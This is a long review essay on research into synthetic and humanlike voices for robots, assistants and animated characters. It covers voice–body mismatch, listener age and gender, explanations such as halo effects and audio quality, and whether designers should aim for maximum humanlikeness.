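A human voice may have an average advantage over a robotic one, $V$, and matching the voice to the body may add a separate benefit, $M$. The human voice's advantage is then $V + M$ on a human body and $V - M$ on a robot's, so a robotic voice is the better choice for a robot only if $M$ is larger than $V$.

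Choi, Koilias and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Appearance and Voice Mismatch of Virtual Characters*, had 21 students put together a jigsaw puzzle in virtual reality four times, with a partner that looked like either a man or a robot and spoke in either a humanlike or a robotic voice. On a five-point scale of how much the students liked the partner, the humanlike voice averaged 3.75 and the robotic one 2.99, so $V$ is 0.76. The partner's looks made no significant difference. Since 0.76 is averaged over the two looks, if students had liked the robot more with the robotic voice, the humanlike voice would have raised the man's rating by more than 1.5 points, which seems a lot.

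The researchers conclude that the humanlike voice helped even on the robot. They found that the effect of the voice depended on the body, but they published averages only for each body and each voice, not for the four combinations, so the size of $M$ is unknown. The "human" voice was also synthetic, a cheerful one from Microsoft, and the robotic voice was the same voice with an echo and with lowered and slowed copies mixed in. As with the metallic version of Vicki, people's dislike of the audio effects may explain part of the difference.

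Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues (2024), in *Talking body*, ran a much larger test with 785 people. Each person watched one three-minute video in which a woman planned a holiday with an assistant called Otto. Otto was either a smart speaker or a humanoid robot and had one of four male voices:

- a recording of a man
- an "AI" voice from the company NaturalReader
- the older-sounding voice built into Apple computers
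- the man's recording with robotic effects added

The effects on the last voice went wrong, and 32 of the 195 people who heard it complained that it was unclear, weird or unpleasant. The researchers therefore based their main conclusions on the other three voices.

Otto's body made no significant difference to how likeable people found him, and there was no sign that any voice suited one body better than the other. With 590 people left in the analysis, a large matching effect would probably have shown up. But people are used to smart speakers with pleasant human-sounding voices, so a human voice from a speaker may not seem mismatched the way it does from a robot with a face. The speaker even seemed slightly more humanlike than the robot. The researchers suggest that the robot's appearance raised expectations that it failed to meet.

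People liked Otto least with the Apple voice, and equally well with the AI voice and the human recording. In a separate test, 216 people who heard all four voices had rated the human recording as clearly more lifelike than the AI one. The more lifelike human recording brought no measurable gain in liking over the AI voice, which is further evidence that liking levels off as voices approach human. However, each viewer of the videos heard only one voice, and small differences are harder to notice without a comparison.

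Trust did not depend on the body, nor on the voice once the researchers left out the faulty one. It was high in every version, probably because every viewer saw Otto complete the booking.

### Animated characters

Animated characters are a harder test of the mismatch idea because they can look nearly human. In *The Influence of Synthetic Voice on the Evaluation of a Virtual Character*, Cabral, Cowan and colleagues (2017) made a realistic animated man from a 3D scan of an actor. They showed 31 staff and students in Dublin eight clips of him, each about ten seconds long. Some people heard the actor's own recordings. The others heard the same recordings after a program had broken them down and rebuilt them to sound artificial. The rebuilt recordings kept the actor's timing and much of his expression, so the comparison is mostly about sound quality.

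People liked the real voice much more, by about 1.4 standard deviations, and found it more expressive and easier to understand. But they did not rate the character as significantly more appealing, credible or humanlike with the real voice, and they thought both voices matched his appearance about equally well. Cabral and colleagues suggest that films and games have accustomed people to animated characters with human voices.

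A listener can evidently dislike a voice without judging the character much more harshly. But the experiment can't rule out that the voice affected opinions of the character, because with about 15 people hearing each voice, it could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more.

Some of the same researchers later tested a more realistic character with many more people. In *Sympathy for the digital* (Higgins, Zibrek and colleagues, 2022), 229 people met a photorealistic woman in virtual reality, in a sad, friendly or unfriendly scene. To make the actress's voice sound unnatural, the researchers removed her breaths, smoothed her pitch, slowed her speech and made her vocal tract sound a fifth shorter. The unnatural voice changed how much concern people felt for her, but not their sense that someone was there with them. A second experiment used an ordinary screen,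 a still more realistic version of her and an additional text-to-speech voice. This time, the voice affected people's sense that someone was there, but not their empathy.

Higgins and colleagues say the affinity ratings in the second experiment fit the theory that mismatches cause eeriness. But the woman looked realistic in both experiments, so every poor voice was also mismatched, and people may have just disliked the poor voices. Testing the same voices with a cartoonish or mechanical character would have separated the two explanations. Higgins and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ferstl and colleagues in which a more natural voice was better even when it didn't match the character's appearance.

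Evidence from older game characters has a similar problem. In *Uncanny behaviour in survival horror games*, Tinwell, Grimshaw and Williams had 100 people rate clips of twelve virtual characters and one real person. How strange a character seemed was strongly related to how human its voice sounded and how human its facial expression looked. A studio that spends little on voices may also spend little on faces, so these thirteen clips can't show how much of the strangeness came from the voice.

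The evidence against Mitchell's result is therefore suggestive but not decisive. None of the later experiments covered here combined a real person's face with a robotic voice, and two of the three larger or newer ones measured liking more directly than eeriness. Liking is probably the more useful measure for designers of robots and characters, and a better voice has not noticeably reduced it for any of these bodies.

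### Finding a voice that fits

A robot may still need a particular kind of voice, even if it doesn't need a robotic one. In *Giving Robots a Voice*, van Rijn, Weitz and colleagues (2024) let people in the UK use eight sliders to build voices for pictures of 175 real robots. Five sliders changed the speaker, one changed the speed, one chose a robotic effect such as an echo-like flanger, and one set the strength of that effect.

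Each robot started with a random voice. Five people each moved the same slider until the voice seemed to fit the picture, and the middle of their five settings became the starting point for five more people, who adjusted a different slider. The process took 803 participants and 15 or 16 rounds, so each slider was used in about two rounds. In ratings by another 142 people, the fit improved until each slider had been used in about one round, then levelled off.

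The final voices fitted the robots significantly better than random ones did, but their average rating for fit was only 3.4 out of 5. Van Rijn and colleagues think their software may not have been expressive enough, or that people disagree about what a given robot should sound like. Both explanations are plausible. Participants saw a still picture of the robot against a white background and heard one neutral sentence, so they had to guess what the robot was for.

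People also described the pictures and the finished voices using the same 40 terms. Femininity, youth and cuteness were among the qualities that carried over most consistently from a robot's appearance to its voice. "Humanoid" hardly carried over, so a robot with a human shape didn't reliably get a more human voice. Gender didn't carry over completely either, since only 13% of the robots looked female but 49% of the finished voices sounded female.

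Voices that people described as mechanical and robotic also tended to be called creepy and unpleasant, so matching the voice to the robot's body is a weaker argument for robotic voices than it first appears. However, van Rijn and colleagues asked which voice fitted the robot, not which one people liked, and an unpleasant voice could fit an unpleasant robot.

Listeners also imagine a body to go with a voice. In *Robot Voices in Daily Life*, listeners pictured a more human robot when its voice was more realistic. The paper suggests studying these associations so that designers can match sound and shape. Otherwise, people who hear a humanlike voice first may be surprised when they see a mechanical-looking product.

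### Different jobs

Otto only booked holidays, so his experiment can't show whether the preferred voice depends on the job. *Identifying synthetic voices' qualities for conversational agents* (Cuciniello, Amorese and colleagues, 2022) covered four kinds of work. The researchers played four synthetic Italian voices to 186 people in southern Italy. Two voices, Antonio and Giulia, came from a company that specialises in speech software. The other two, Edoardo and Clara, came from a cheaper online service, and the researchers and the company's experts classed them as low quality. Each voice introduced itself and offered help with daily activities, and listeners then judged how well it would suit each kind of work.

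Antonio and Giulia, the better male and female voices, seemed more suitable than the poorer voices for healthcare and front-office work. For security work, Antonio had a clear advantage over both poorer voices, and young adults also preferred it to Giulia. For housework, only Edoardo, the poorer male voice, did clearly worse. A better voice was never a disadvantage, but job stereotypes affected which voice seemed right for the work.

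Listeners made these guesses quickly, after hearing a voice speak for only a few seconds and say nothing about nursing or security. Experts also judged the two pairs to differ in quality, and the researchers did not ask listeners how human each voice sounded.

The Linz researchers found that a more human voice raised acceptance most in care and least in information and navigation. Im and colleagues' finding that people preferred a synthetic voice for functional tasks is consistent with this, as is Dickerson and colleagues' advice on emotional characters.

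The pattern is plausible, and it recurs across countries and products. But people in Linz only imagined the jobs, and the woman's voice affected people's concern for her in only one of the two Dublin experiments. The evidence would be more convincing if people had used the same assistant for weeks, both for company and to check bus times.

The job could also change how much the body matters. Haresamudram and colleagues mention a workplace experiment in which people trusted a robot and a smart speaker differently, but viewers in their own travel experiment did not. The two experiments used different robots, so the workplace may not explain the different results.

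### Older and younger listeners

Cuciniello and colleagues divided their listeners into four age groups of about 45 to 49 people, and the groups reacted very differently. The table shows how willing each group was to have a long interaction with the voices, from 1 (unwilling) to 5 (very willing). The published scale runs the other way, so the scores are reversed here. Each column averages two voices.

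| Listeners | Average age | Antonio and Giulia (better) | Edoardo and Clara (poorer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adolescents | 15 | 3.78 | 3.48 |
| Young adults | 28 | 4.18 | 3.44 |
| Middle-aged | 49 | 3.90 | 2.98 |
| Seniors | 75 | 4.56 | 4.47 |

The seniors liked every voice, and their ratings of good and poor voices differed by only about 0.1 points, compared with 0.9 in the middle-aged group. Cuciniello and colleagues suggest that older people have less experience with technology and notice differences in quality less. Hearing loss could also make these differences harder to notice, but the study did not test hearing.

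Two other explanations are possible. The seniors' scores were so close to the top of the scale that the better voices had little room to score higher. Older volunteers may also be more inclined to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the questionnaire's longer scales included both positive and negative statements, and the seniors still gave the poorer voices good ratings on them.

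A Japanese study with far more listeners found the opposite age difference in overall ratings. In *Who Finds This Voice Attractive?*, Suda, Watanabe and Takamichi (2024) had 885 people each rate 30 clips from a set of 1,800. The clips were human speech from YouTube videos whose viewers had praised the voices. Listeners under 30 gave higher scores than listeners in general. Older Italians might have been unusually generous because the machine was offering help, a reason that would not apply to older Japanese listeners rating strangers on YouTube.

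Age has no consistent effect on how much people like voices in general. Older Americans were slightly keener to interact with every voice in the experiment by Bruder and colleagues, but older listeners in the Potsdam study gave lower ratings on some scales. The finding that older people care less about voice quality is more interesting, but it comes from one sample of 49 seniors and four voices.

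The Italian listeners also said how old they would like a voice to sound. Most of the adolescents chose the youngest option, 19 to 28, and most of the young adults chose 29 to 38. The middle-aged listeners most often chose 39 to 48, but 36% preferred a voice about ten years younger. About a quarter of the seniors wanted a voice of 59 or older, and slightly more wanted one of 29 to 38. Judging by this one study, people seem to like voices of about their own age until they are old, when many prefer a younger one.

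### Women, men and non-binary listeners

Men in the Japanese study rated women's voices higher than men's, while women rated the two about equally. Women also gave lower scores overall and used more of the scale. The average scores from men and women agreed strongly, but a few clips divided them. One, of a young man acting, appealed mainly to women, and another got the top score from several men and the lowest from several women.

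None of these patterns applies consistently to synthetic voices. In the Potsdam study, women liked Watson's female voice more than men did, the reverse of the Japanese pattern. In the Italian study, men and women did not differ in willingness to interact or on any of the appeal scales. They differed only on housework, for which older men found the voices more suitable than older women did.

Researchers have also begun to include non-binary listeners in their studies. De Cet, Seaborn and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing Ambiguity*, played six synthetic voices to 74 women, 74 men and 74 non-binary people in the UK. Developers had designed all six to sound neither clearly male nor clearly female, which is one way to avoid the stereotypes that come with assistants like Alexa.

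Men and women gave similar ratings, but non-binary listeners trusted the voices less, found them less humanlike, and disliked them more than women did. De Cet and colleagues suggest that non-binary people may not feel represented by the voices, or may listen more critically because they have more at stake.

This difference is less certain than it looks from the published statistics. Each person rated six voices, but the researchers seem to have treated all 1,332 ratings as though they came from different people, judging by the degrees of freedom in the analysis. They also told half the listeners beforehand that the voices were ambiguous. They say in the discussion that this made non-binary listeners more negative, but in their results the most negative were the ones who hadn't been told.

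Even on the published figures, the differences between groups are small compared with the differences between voices. The choice of voice accounted for about 48% of the variation in humanlikeness ratings, and the listener's gender for about 1%. The voices rank almost the same on the two qualities (ratings on a seven-point scale):

| Voice | Humanlikeness | Appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | 1.84 | 2.33 |
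| Can_1 | 2.09 | 2.86 |
| Can_2 | 2.73 | 3.41 |
| Mini | 2.75 | 3.27 |
| Blue | 3.38 | 3.60 |
| Fable | 5.42 | 5.07 |

The rank correlation between sounding human and being liked is .94, so the usual link also holds for voices of ambiguous gender. Fable was the only voice with a British accent, which may have helped it with British listeners. One participant wrote, "I like the British one the best (maybe because I'm British?)". But the accent can't explain the whole pattern, because the correlation is still .90 without Fable.

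Sam's low position is surprising because its developers, Danielescu and colleagues, worked with non-binary and transgender people, and non-binary respondents in their survey of 1,010 people gave a non-binary voice high ratings for trust and intelligence. Men in that survey tended to favour a masculine voice and women a feminine one, although between 23% and 36% of respondents had no preference. The two studies compared different voices, which could explain the conflict. De Cet and colleagues also describe another experiment in which women trusted a gender-ambiguous voice more than men did, but they found no such difference among their own listeners. The link between a listener's gender and the voice they prefer isn't stable enough for a company to choose a voice on that basis.

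### Language and temperament

The most consistent difference between listeners is how well they know the language. In both the Potsdam study and the German experiments by Wester and Larrouy-Maestri, people who knew the language less well, or not at all, judged synthetic voices less harshly.

Culture is harder to assess. Van Rijn and colleagues and De Cet and colleagues recruited listeners in the UK, Cuciniello and colleagues recruited them in one region of Italy, and Suda and colleagues recruited people who understand Japanese. None of them played the same voices to people in different countries, so the difference between Italian and Japanese listeners could come from the voices, the questions or the culture.

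There is even less evidence on temperament. It consists mainly of the tentative result for openness to experience in Linz and the short questionnaire on autistic traits that Bruder and colleagues used. Scores on that questionnaire can explain only a small part of why their listeners disagreed so much.

Some of that disagreement depends on the voice rather than the kind of listener. When Suda and colleagues mapped their clips by acoustic similarity, they found areas where nearly everyone gave similar scores and others where opinions split. A developer who can't know who will be listening could therefore look for a voice with a high average score and little disagreement.

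## Does humanlikeness cause the appeal or only accompany it?

Sounding human probably causes some of a voice's appeal, but less than the correlations suggest. The best evidence is that people rated the same recording higher when they thought a person was speaking, a difference the sound can't explain. This shows the effect of listeners' beliefs, though, and designers mostly change how a voice sounds. Experiments that alter the sound rarely measure both humanlikeness and liking, and they tend to change other qualities of the voice too.

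Humanlikeness may make a voice more appealing because people respond to a humanlike voice as they would to a person, or because they find it easier to follow. People who like a voice may instead rate it higher on everything, including humanlikeness. Or better audio may raise ratings of both humanlikeness and appeal, without either affecting the other.

### Social habits

In 1994 Clifford Nass and colleagues had a desktop computer teach students some facts, test them and praise its own teaching. The students answered questions about its performance, some on the same computer and some on an identical one in another room. Those who used the same computer gave more positive answers, much as people are kinder about a teacher when the teacher is asking. The researchers concluded that people automatically apply social habits to machines, an idea now called "computers are social actors" (CASA). Heyselaar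 (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, explains their reasoning. For nearly all of human evolution only living creatures behaved socially, so people react to social cues from a computer as if they came from a person, even when they know it is a machine.

It isn't obvious what this predicts for voices. If any speech triggers social habits, a synthesiser from 1974 triggers them too, and making the voice more humanlike does not strengthen the response. If the reaction grows with the number of human cues, a more humanlike voice should get a stronger reaction, though not necessarily a friendlier one. *Differences in Gradient Emotion Perception* (Cohn, Raveh and colleagues, 2020) cites a bargaining game in which people became angry and spiteful towards a computer that had treated them unfairly.

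The original finding also looks less certain now. Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132 people instead of 20. Both groups scored 5.7 on an index of how positive their answers were, whereas the original groups scored 5.6 (same computer) and 4.5 (different computer). The original difference was about 1.6 standard deviations, so the new experiment should easily have detected it. Heyselaar concludes that people treat machines as social actors only while the technology is new to them. Heyselaar also suggests that participants may have been polite to both computers because people now assume all computers are connected. This fits the scores fairly well, since both groups were about as positive as the same-computer group in 1994.

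In *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, adults under 30 no longer showed the effect, but people aged 43 to 51 did. In *One size fits all?* (2026), people did not act as considerately towards robots as they do towards other people, even after the researchers adapted the task to suit robots. The 1994 procedure deliberately left out sound, so its failure to replicate is only weak evidence about voices. The label experiments are more relevant. If social reactions were fully automatic, telling people a voice was AI should have made little difference, but it made a fairly large one.

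### Easier listening

Processing fluency is how easy something feels to perceive or understand. According to *Sounds easy, looks nice* (2025), recognising something quickly often brings a slight feeling of pleasure, which people may attribute to the thing itself. If listeners like humanlike voices for this reason, a robotic voice that is just as easy to follow should be equally appealing. A voice should also become more appealing as people get used to it, even if it sounds no more human to them.

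Older synthetic speech took more effort to listen to than natural speech. *The impact of speech type on listening effort and intelligibility* reviews experiments by Govender and colleagues that compared natural speech with four kinds of synthetic speech from a 2011 competition. People who did a second task while listening reacted more slowly when the speech was synthetic. Listeners' pupils, which widen with mental effort, also varied in size with the quality of the speech. Current voice clones probably take much less effort, so the effort explanation fits the older experiments better than the newer ones.

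Some evidence suggests that listening effort affects how people judge a speaker. In *Exposure to nonnative-accented speech reduces listening effort and improves social judgments*, listeners rated speakers with foreign accents as less warm and less competent when the speech was harder to follow, and were less willing to interact with them. They also rated the speakers as more competent as the experiment went on. But the link between effort and ratings was weak, so ease of listening is unlikely to explain a correlation as strong as the .699 between humanlikeness and pleasantness in Linz.

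Typical human voices may be more attractive without typicality being the cause. The theory predicts that typical voices will be attractive because they are easier to process, and in *Perceptual Fluency and Judgments of Vocal Aesthetics and Stereotypicality*, which used 60 voices, those that sounded more stereotypical were also more attractive. Averaging several voices together should produce a more typical voice, but *No evidence that averaging voices influences attractiveness* (2024) did not find that it made voices more attractive. Perhaps averaged voices aren't easier to process, or typical voices have some other attractive quality that averaging doesn't reproduce.

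Ease may not always please people, either. *Fluency, prediction and motivation* revises the theory so that the effect of ease depends on people's expectations and goals. That would fit the scam-call experiment in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, where people who were trying to catch a fake took very clear speech as a sign of a machine. Someone listening to an audiobook might well enjoy the same clarity.

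### A good impression that spreads

The halo effect, in which a general impression colours judgements of particular qualities, is the explanation that poses the biggest problem for rating experiments. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, showed 118 students a videotaped interview with a Belgian lecturer who spoke English with a strong accent. He acted warm in one version and cold in the other. Students rated their liking for him at 5.48 on an eight-point scale after the warm version and 3.18 after the cold one. About half of those who saw the warm version found his accent appealing, while the great majority of those who saw the cold version found it irritating.

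Most of the students denied that their liking had affected the other ratings, and those who saw the cold version believed the reverse, that his accent, looks and mannerisms had made them like him less. Listeners may therefore be wrong about why they dislike a synthetic voice. In *The Human Takes It All*, people said that they could hear the speaker smiling or opening her mouth, and that this made her seem real. They were probably right about that, but they may not know whether the sounds also made them like her.

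The accent result is less secure than it looks. To check that the lecturer hadn't simply looked nicer in the warm version, Nisbett and Wilson showed both tapes without sound to 34 other students, who rated his looks and mannerisms almost the same. A silent tape can't show whether his accent was the same, and the accent is the part most relevant to voices. The students who heard the lecturer also judged how appealing his accent was, which is close to liking, rather than how strong it was. Whether a voice sounds like a real person is further from liking, so a halo effect on the first judgment may not extend to the second. Cooper and colleagues suspect that liking a speaker can change naturalness ratings, but the lecturer experiment doesn't show this.

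Researchers can reduce the problem by asking different people about humanlikeness and preference, so that nobody can repeat an answer. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* used this design, and the two rankings of its six systems still partly agreed. This doesn't remove the halo completely, because listeners asked only about humanlikeness may still be swayed by how much they like the voice.

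### Better audio as a common cause

Suppose that a voice's technical quality, meaning clean audio and few errors, correlates .8 with humanlikeness and .8 with appeal, and that nothing else connects the two ratings. With all three measured in standard deviations,

$$H = .8\,Q + e_H, \qquad A = .8\,Q + e_A$$

where $H$ is humanlikeness, $A$ is appeal, $Q$ is quality, and the two $e$ terms are everything else that affects each rating. These leftovers are unrelated to quality and to each other, so the only thing that $H$ and $A$ share is $Q$, and their correlation is .8 × .8 = .64. A researcher who hadn't measured quality could easily take this as good evidence that people like voices because they sound human.

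The partial correlation estimates how closely two ratings are related once a third is held constant:

$$r_{HA\cdot Q} = \frac{r_{HA} - r_{HQ}\,r_{AQ}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{HQ}^2)(1 - r_{AQ}^2)}} = \frac{.64 - .8 \times .8}{\sqrt{.36 \times .36}} = \frac{0}{.36} = 0$$

So among voices of equal quality, those that sound more human are no better liked.

This also shows how strong a common cause would need to be in the real experiments. A common cause accounts for a whole correlation when its own correlations with the two ratings multiply to that number. Baird and colleagues found a correlation of .489 across individual ratings, and a quality that correlated .70 with both ratings would explain it. To explain the .699 in *Robot Voices in Daily Life*, the quality would have to correlate about .84 with both. That is high but not absurd for a set of voices that included a metallic version with an echo.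 It would be harder to believe if all the voices had clean audio.

A partial correlation can mislead in both directions. Listeners' ratings of quality are imperfect. If only 70% of the variation in those ratings reflects real quality, the two correlations of .8 shrink to about .67. The partial correlation is then (.64 − .448) / .552, or about .35, even though humanlikeness still has no effect on appeal. The small contribution of humanlikeness in the regression on cute voices could come from the same measurement error.

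It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake, which also affects the Potsdam regressions, and conclude from a zero partial correlation that humanlikeness has no effect on appeal. If people like well-made voices, and sounding human makes a voice seem better made, then humanlikeness causes appeal. But with correlations of .8 at each step, ratings of humanlikeness and appeal would again correlate .64, and their partial correlation, controlling for how well made the voice seems, would again be zero. The formula can't distinguish this chain from a common cause, because both produce the same three correlations. Distinguishing them requires an experiment that changes one of the three variables and tests whether the others change.

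Robert Walter-Terrill, Joan Danielle Ongchoco and Brian Scholl tested the effect of audio quality by modifying recordings to sound as if they came from a poor microphone, while keeping the words understandable. According to Scientific American's *To Win Trust and Admiration, Fix Your Microphone* (2025), more than 5,100 people each heard one script, read by either a person or a computer voice, in which the speaker was applying for a job, looking for a partner or describing a car accident. The abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *Best not to buy cheap audio gear* (2025), reports that tinny audio lowered ratings of intelligence, hireability, credibility and romantic desirability for both kinds of speech.

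Audio quality therefore affects appeal even when the speaker is human. For the common-cause explanation to hold, audio quality must also change how human a voice sounds, but humanlikeness wasn't among the judgements that the researchers describe. Tinny recordings might also be less appealing because they can be tiring to listen to, even when every word is clear. Nadine Lavan, who was not involved in the research, told Scientific American that real hiring decisions involve higher stakes and many more considerations, so the effect may be smaller outside the laboratory.

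### Changing a single voice

Experiments that alter one voice avoid most of the confounding caused by differences between speakers and between systems. In Zhu and colleagues' (2022) Alexa chatbot experiment, a more expressive voice did not change users' ratings. Bruder and colleagues report that the more human the outside judges found the bot, the more they liked it, especially when it spoke expressively.

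The users' ratings don't show whether humanlikeness causes liking, because the treatment didn't change their humanlikeness ratings either. The outside judges' ratings are more interesting, but within each condition they still show only a correlation. Judges might have rated the expressive bot as more human because they liked it.

Users and judges may differ because judges can give the voice more attention. Someone in a conversation is also thinking about what to say next and whether the bot has understood, so a slightly livelier voice may matter little to them. But users don't ignore delivery altogether. Cohn and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people rated conversations with an Alexa chatbot more highly when it used expressive interjections.

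In their own experiment, Cohn and colleagues applied identical processing to Alexa and to a human speaker called Amanda. Software made 15 neutral sentences sound 33% or 66% "happier", mostly by raising the pitch and brightening the sound, and 99 American students rated how positive and how excited each one was, from 0 to 100. At the higher setting, these ratings had changed by the following amounts:

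| Voice | Change in positivity | Change in excitement |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa | +0.2 | +3.5 |
| Amanda | +2.9 | +5.6 |

The same change in sound therefore had a larger effect with the human voice. The students knew which voice was which and may have expected less emotion from a machine, or Alexa's own sound may have hidden the change. The effects were small partly because the processing was very mild. At 66%, the pitch rose by only about a fifth of a semitone, whereas Mandai and colleagues shifted their voices by three semitones.

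The students rated Alexa's humanlikeness only once, on an unaltered sentence, so the experiment can't show whether sounding happier also made it sound more human. Those who gave Alexa higher anthropomorphism scores heard its unaltered sentences as slightly more positive. But that score added together ratings for humanlike, natural, comforting and warm, and the last two are close to liking.

The timing of breaths evidently affects how human a synthetic voice sounds, so adding breaths may not be a simple way to change humanlikeness alone. In *Frame-Wise Breath Detection with Self-Training* (2024), engineers trained the same speech model with and without marks for where speakers had breathed, and forty native English speakers rated how natural the results sounded. Inaccurate marks made the speech sound less natural, and accurate ones avoided that loss. The engineers didn't ask whether listeners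 liked the voices, so this is evidence about humanlikeness only.

Hesitations are more useful for separating the explanations because they may make a voice sound both more human and less pleasant. People in the scam-call experiment took "um", pauses and repetitions as signs of a human speaker. But *Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding* (2023), a research review, describes an experiment in which synthetic speech sounded most confident without fillers and least confident with a filler in the middle of the sentence. Listeners to the Mandarin clones found confident delivery more pleasant. If an experiment confirmed both effects in the same voice, it would show that being more humanlike isn't enough to make a voice more appealing.

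Expressiveness can also make a voice more appealing in one job but not in another. In *EmojiVoice* (2025), people who heard a robot tell a story preferred the voice whose emotion changed from phrase to phrase. One said that another voice, called "Pleasant", "was interesting at first but became boring over time". But people choosing a voice for a robot helper preferred the Pleasant voice. The voices presumably sounded about equally human in both jobs, so humanlikeness can't explain why the preference changed.

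### An experiment that could separate the explanations

No single alteration can settle the question, because anything that makes a voice sound more human will probably change something else as well. A better design would make several different changes to the same voices and compare their effects:

| What researchers change | Explanation under test | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| Add well-placed breaths to clean speech | Humanlikeness causes appeal | Both ratings rise |
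| Let some listeners practise with the voice first | Easier listening | Appeal rises as effort falls, while humanlikeness stays the same |
| Describe the speaker as kind or unkind before an identical clip | Halo | The "kind" speaker sounds more human |
| Make the audio tinny | Common cause | Both ratings fall, for people as well as machines |

The researchers could test every version with the human label and with the AI label. That would show how much of the appeal comes from believing that a person is speaking, and whether the label changes how human the voice sounds, which Fan and Liu don't report.

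If humanlikeness causes appeal, each added point of humanlikeness should raise appeal by the same amount, however researchers produce it. Suppose that breaths raise humanlikeness by 0.5 points and appeal by 0.2, and that more natural timing raises them by 1.0 and 0.4. Both changes then add 0.4 points of appeal per point of humanlikeness, as predicted. But if hesitations raise humanlikeness by 0.5 points and lower appeal by 0.1, listeners must be reacting to something else in the hesitations. The existing evidence leans towards the second pattern, since pitch variation raised preference for the customer-service voices more than it raised their humanlikeness.

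Separate groups should rate humanlikeness and appeal, to limit the halo effect. A third group could use the scales in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, which separately measure how mechanical, expressive and easy to understand a voice is, and how clean the audio is. These ratings would show, for example, whether the breaths had also changed the clarity. Giving people a second task while they listen, as in Govender's experiments, would measure effort without relying on self-reports.

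The experiment would also need dozens of speakers. With only one or two, a breath that happened to suit a particular voice could look like a general effect. Some participants should talk to the voices, because people who used Zhu's chatbot gave different answers from people who overheard it.

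## Should designers make synthetic voices sound as human as they can?

Designers have good reasons to make a synthetic voice clear, lively and pleasant, but maximum humanlikeness is a poor goal in itself. People often like and trust a voice more when it sounds more human. The added trust is useful if the machine is reliable, but a problem if it gives wrong information or is used to sell something. Critics who want machines to sound like machines have a good case on honesty, but machine-like voices would probably be less pleasant and harder for some people to follow. For most products, the best compromise seems to be a good voice with a statement at the start that it is an AI.

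### Trust and the sense that somebody is there

The commercial case for humanlike voices includes trust as well as liking. Chérif and Lemoine (2019), in *Anthropomorphic virtual assistants and the reactions of Internet users*, compared a human voice with a synthetic one for a website's virtual assistant. Consumers who heard the human voice had a stronger impression of social presence, the feeling that somebody is there. They also trusted the assistant more and had stronger behavioural intentions, such as plans to buy something or come back.

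This is mainly of historical interest, because the synthetic voices of 2019 were much easier to recognise than current ones. Even with older synthetic voices, human voices didn't always have an advantage. Abdulrahman and Richards tested a stress adviser that seemed about as trustworthy and as present with a basic text-to-speech voice as with a recorded human one.

Kusz and Lemoine (2022), in *Influence of the assistant's voice on user reactions*, later found a limit to the argument when they interviewed 15 users of voice assistants. The type of voice affected social presence and trust, as in the earlier experiment, but a synthetic voice that imitated a human perfectly made people think worse of the assistant. Fifteen interviews can't show how common this reaction is. The reaction resembles the complaint of the radio listeners who felt that their station had lied to them, so these users may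 have objected to the pretence more than to the sound.

### Trustworthy voices that aren't human

Listeners can trust a synthetic voice even if it doesn't sound more human than a real one. In *Evaluating trustworthiness across ethnically diverse human and commercial synthesised voices*, Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann played 12 voices to 180 listeners in the UK. Six were recordings of people and six came from Narakeet, a commercial text-to-speech service. Each set had a man and a woman from each of three groups, White, Black and South Asian, with the synthetic voices given accents meant to suggest the group. The voices spoke short sentences such as "You may bring a friend with you", and listeners rated how trustworthy each speaker sounded from 1 to 7.

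The people recorded everything twice, once in their ordinary tone and once while trying to sound trustworthy. By the published statistics, the synthetic voices scored about 0.9 points higher than the ordinary recordings. The difference from the deliberately trustworthy recordings was only about 0.05 points (p = .35). According to the abstract, the synthetic voices sounded less trustworthy than people who were trying to, but that was true only for the two White speakers, who scored higher than all the synthetic voices. The Black and South Asian speakers scored about the same as the synthetic voices or slightly lower.

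Human speakers gained almost a full point by trying to sound trustworthy, which is a large gain for a change of tone. A designer who wants trust may therefore get more from a warm delivery than from a slightly more humanlike voice, although the researchers didn't measure humanlikeness.

The synthetic voices also had unfair advantages. The human speakers recorded themselves at home on their own microphones, and tinny audio alone makes a speaker seem less credible. One man took 2.7 seconds per sentence in his ordinary tone, compared with about 1.5 for the synthetic voices, and faster speech was associated with higher trust. With only two people in each ethnic group, individual quirks like these can easily look like differences between groups.

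### A voice that promises too much

Roger Moore, a speech technology researcher at the University of Sheffield, objects to humanlike voices for a different reason. He thinks they mislead people about what a machine can do. In *Is Spoken Language All-or-Nothing* (Moore, 2016), he starts from the "habitability gap", an idea from the engineer Mike Phillips. A telephone menu that accepts only "yes" or "no" is easy to use because the caller knows what to say. A system becomes more useful as it accepts more kinds of sentence, until people can no longer tell what it will understand and it suddenly becomes much harder to use.

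Phillips's curve looks much like Mori's uncanny valley, and Moore thinks the two have the same cause. In his mathematical model of the valley, tension arises when different cues put a thing in different categories, for example when it looks like a machine but sounds like a person. He applies the same reasoning to a system's abilities. A human voice suggests a human listener, so people speak to the system as they would to a person, and the system fails.

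Moore's rule is that designers should match every part of a voice system, including speech recognition, language understanding and the voice itself, to the weakest part. If the system understands little, its voice shouldn't suggest otherwise, so a robot should have a robot voice. He often quotes the line "better to be a good machine than a bad person", by the interface designer Bruce Balentine.

In *A 'Canny' Approach to Spoken Language Interfaces*, Moore (2019) recommends that a device's size determine the apparent length of its vocal tract, its material determine the timbre of its voice, and its cognitive abilities determine how complex its sentences are.

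The advice on size shows how hard the rule is to apply literally. The vocal tract behaves roughly like a tube closed at one end, whose lowest resonance is

$$F_1 = \frac{c}{4L}$$

where $c$ is the speed of sound in warm, moist air, about 350 metres per second, and $L$ is the length of the tube. A 17 cm adult tract gives about 515 Hz. A smart speaker 10 cm tall would get 350 / 0.4, or 875 Hz, which is roughly what a toddler's vocal tract produces. Japanese listeners would probably find the voice cute, but few people would want a toddler to read out their bank balance. A more sensible reading is that a small device shouldn't boom.

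The rest of the argument has less evidence behind it than its logic suggests. Moore cites a survey in which only 13% of people used a service such as Siri every day, while 46% had tried one once and given up. But they mainly blamed inaccuracy and a lack of privacy, which a robotic voice wouldn't have fixed, though it might have made the inaccuracy less surprising.

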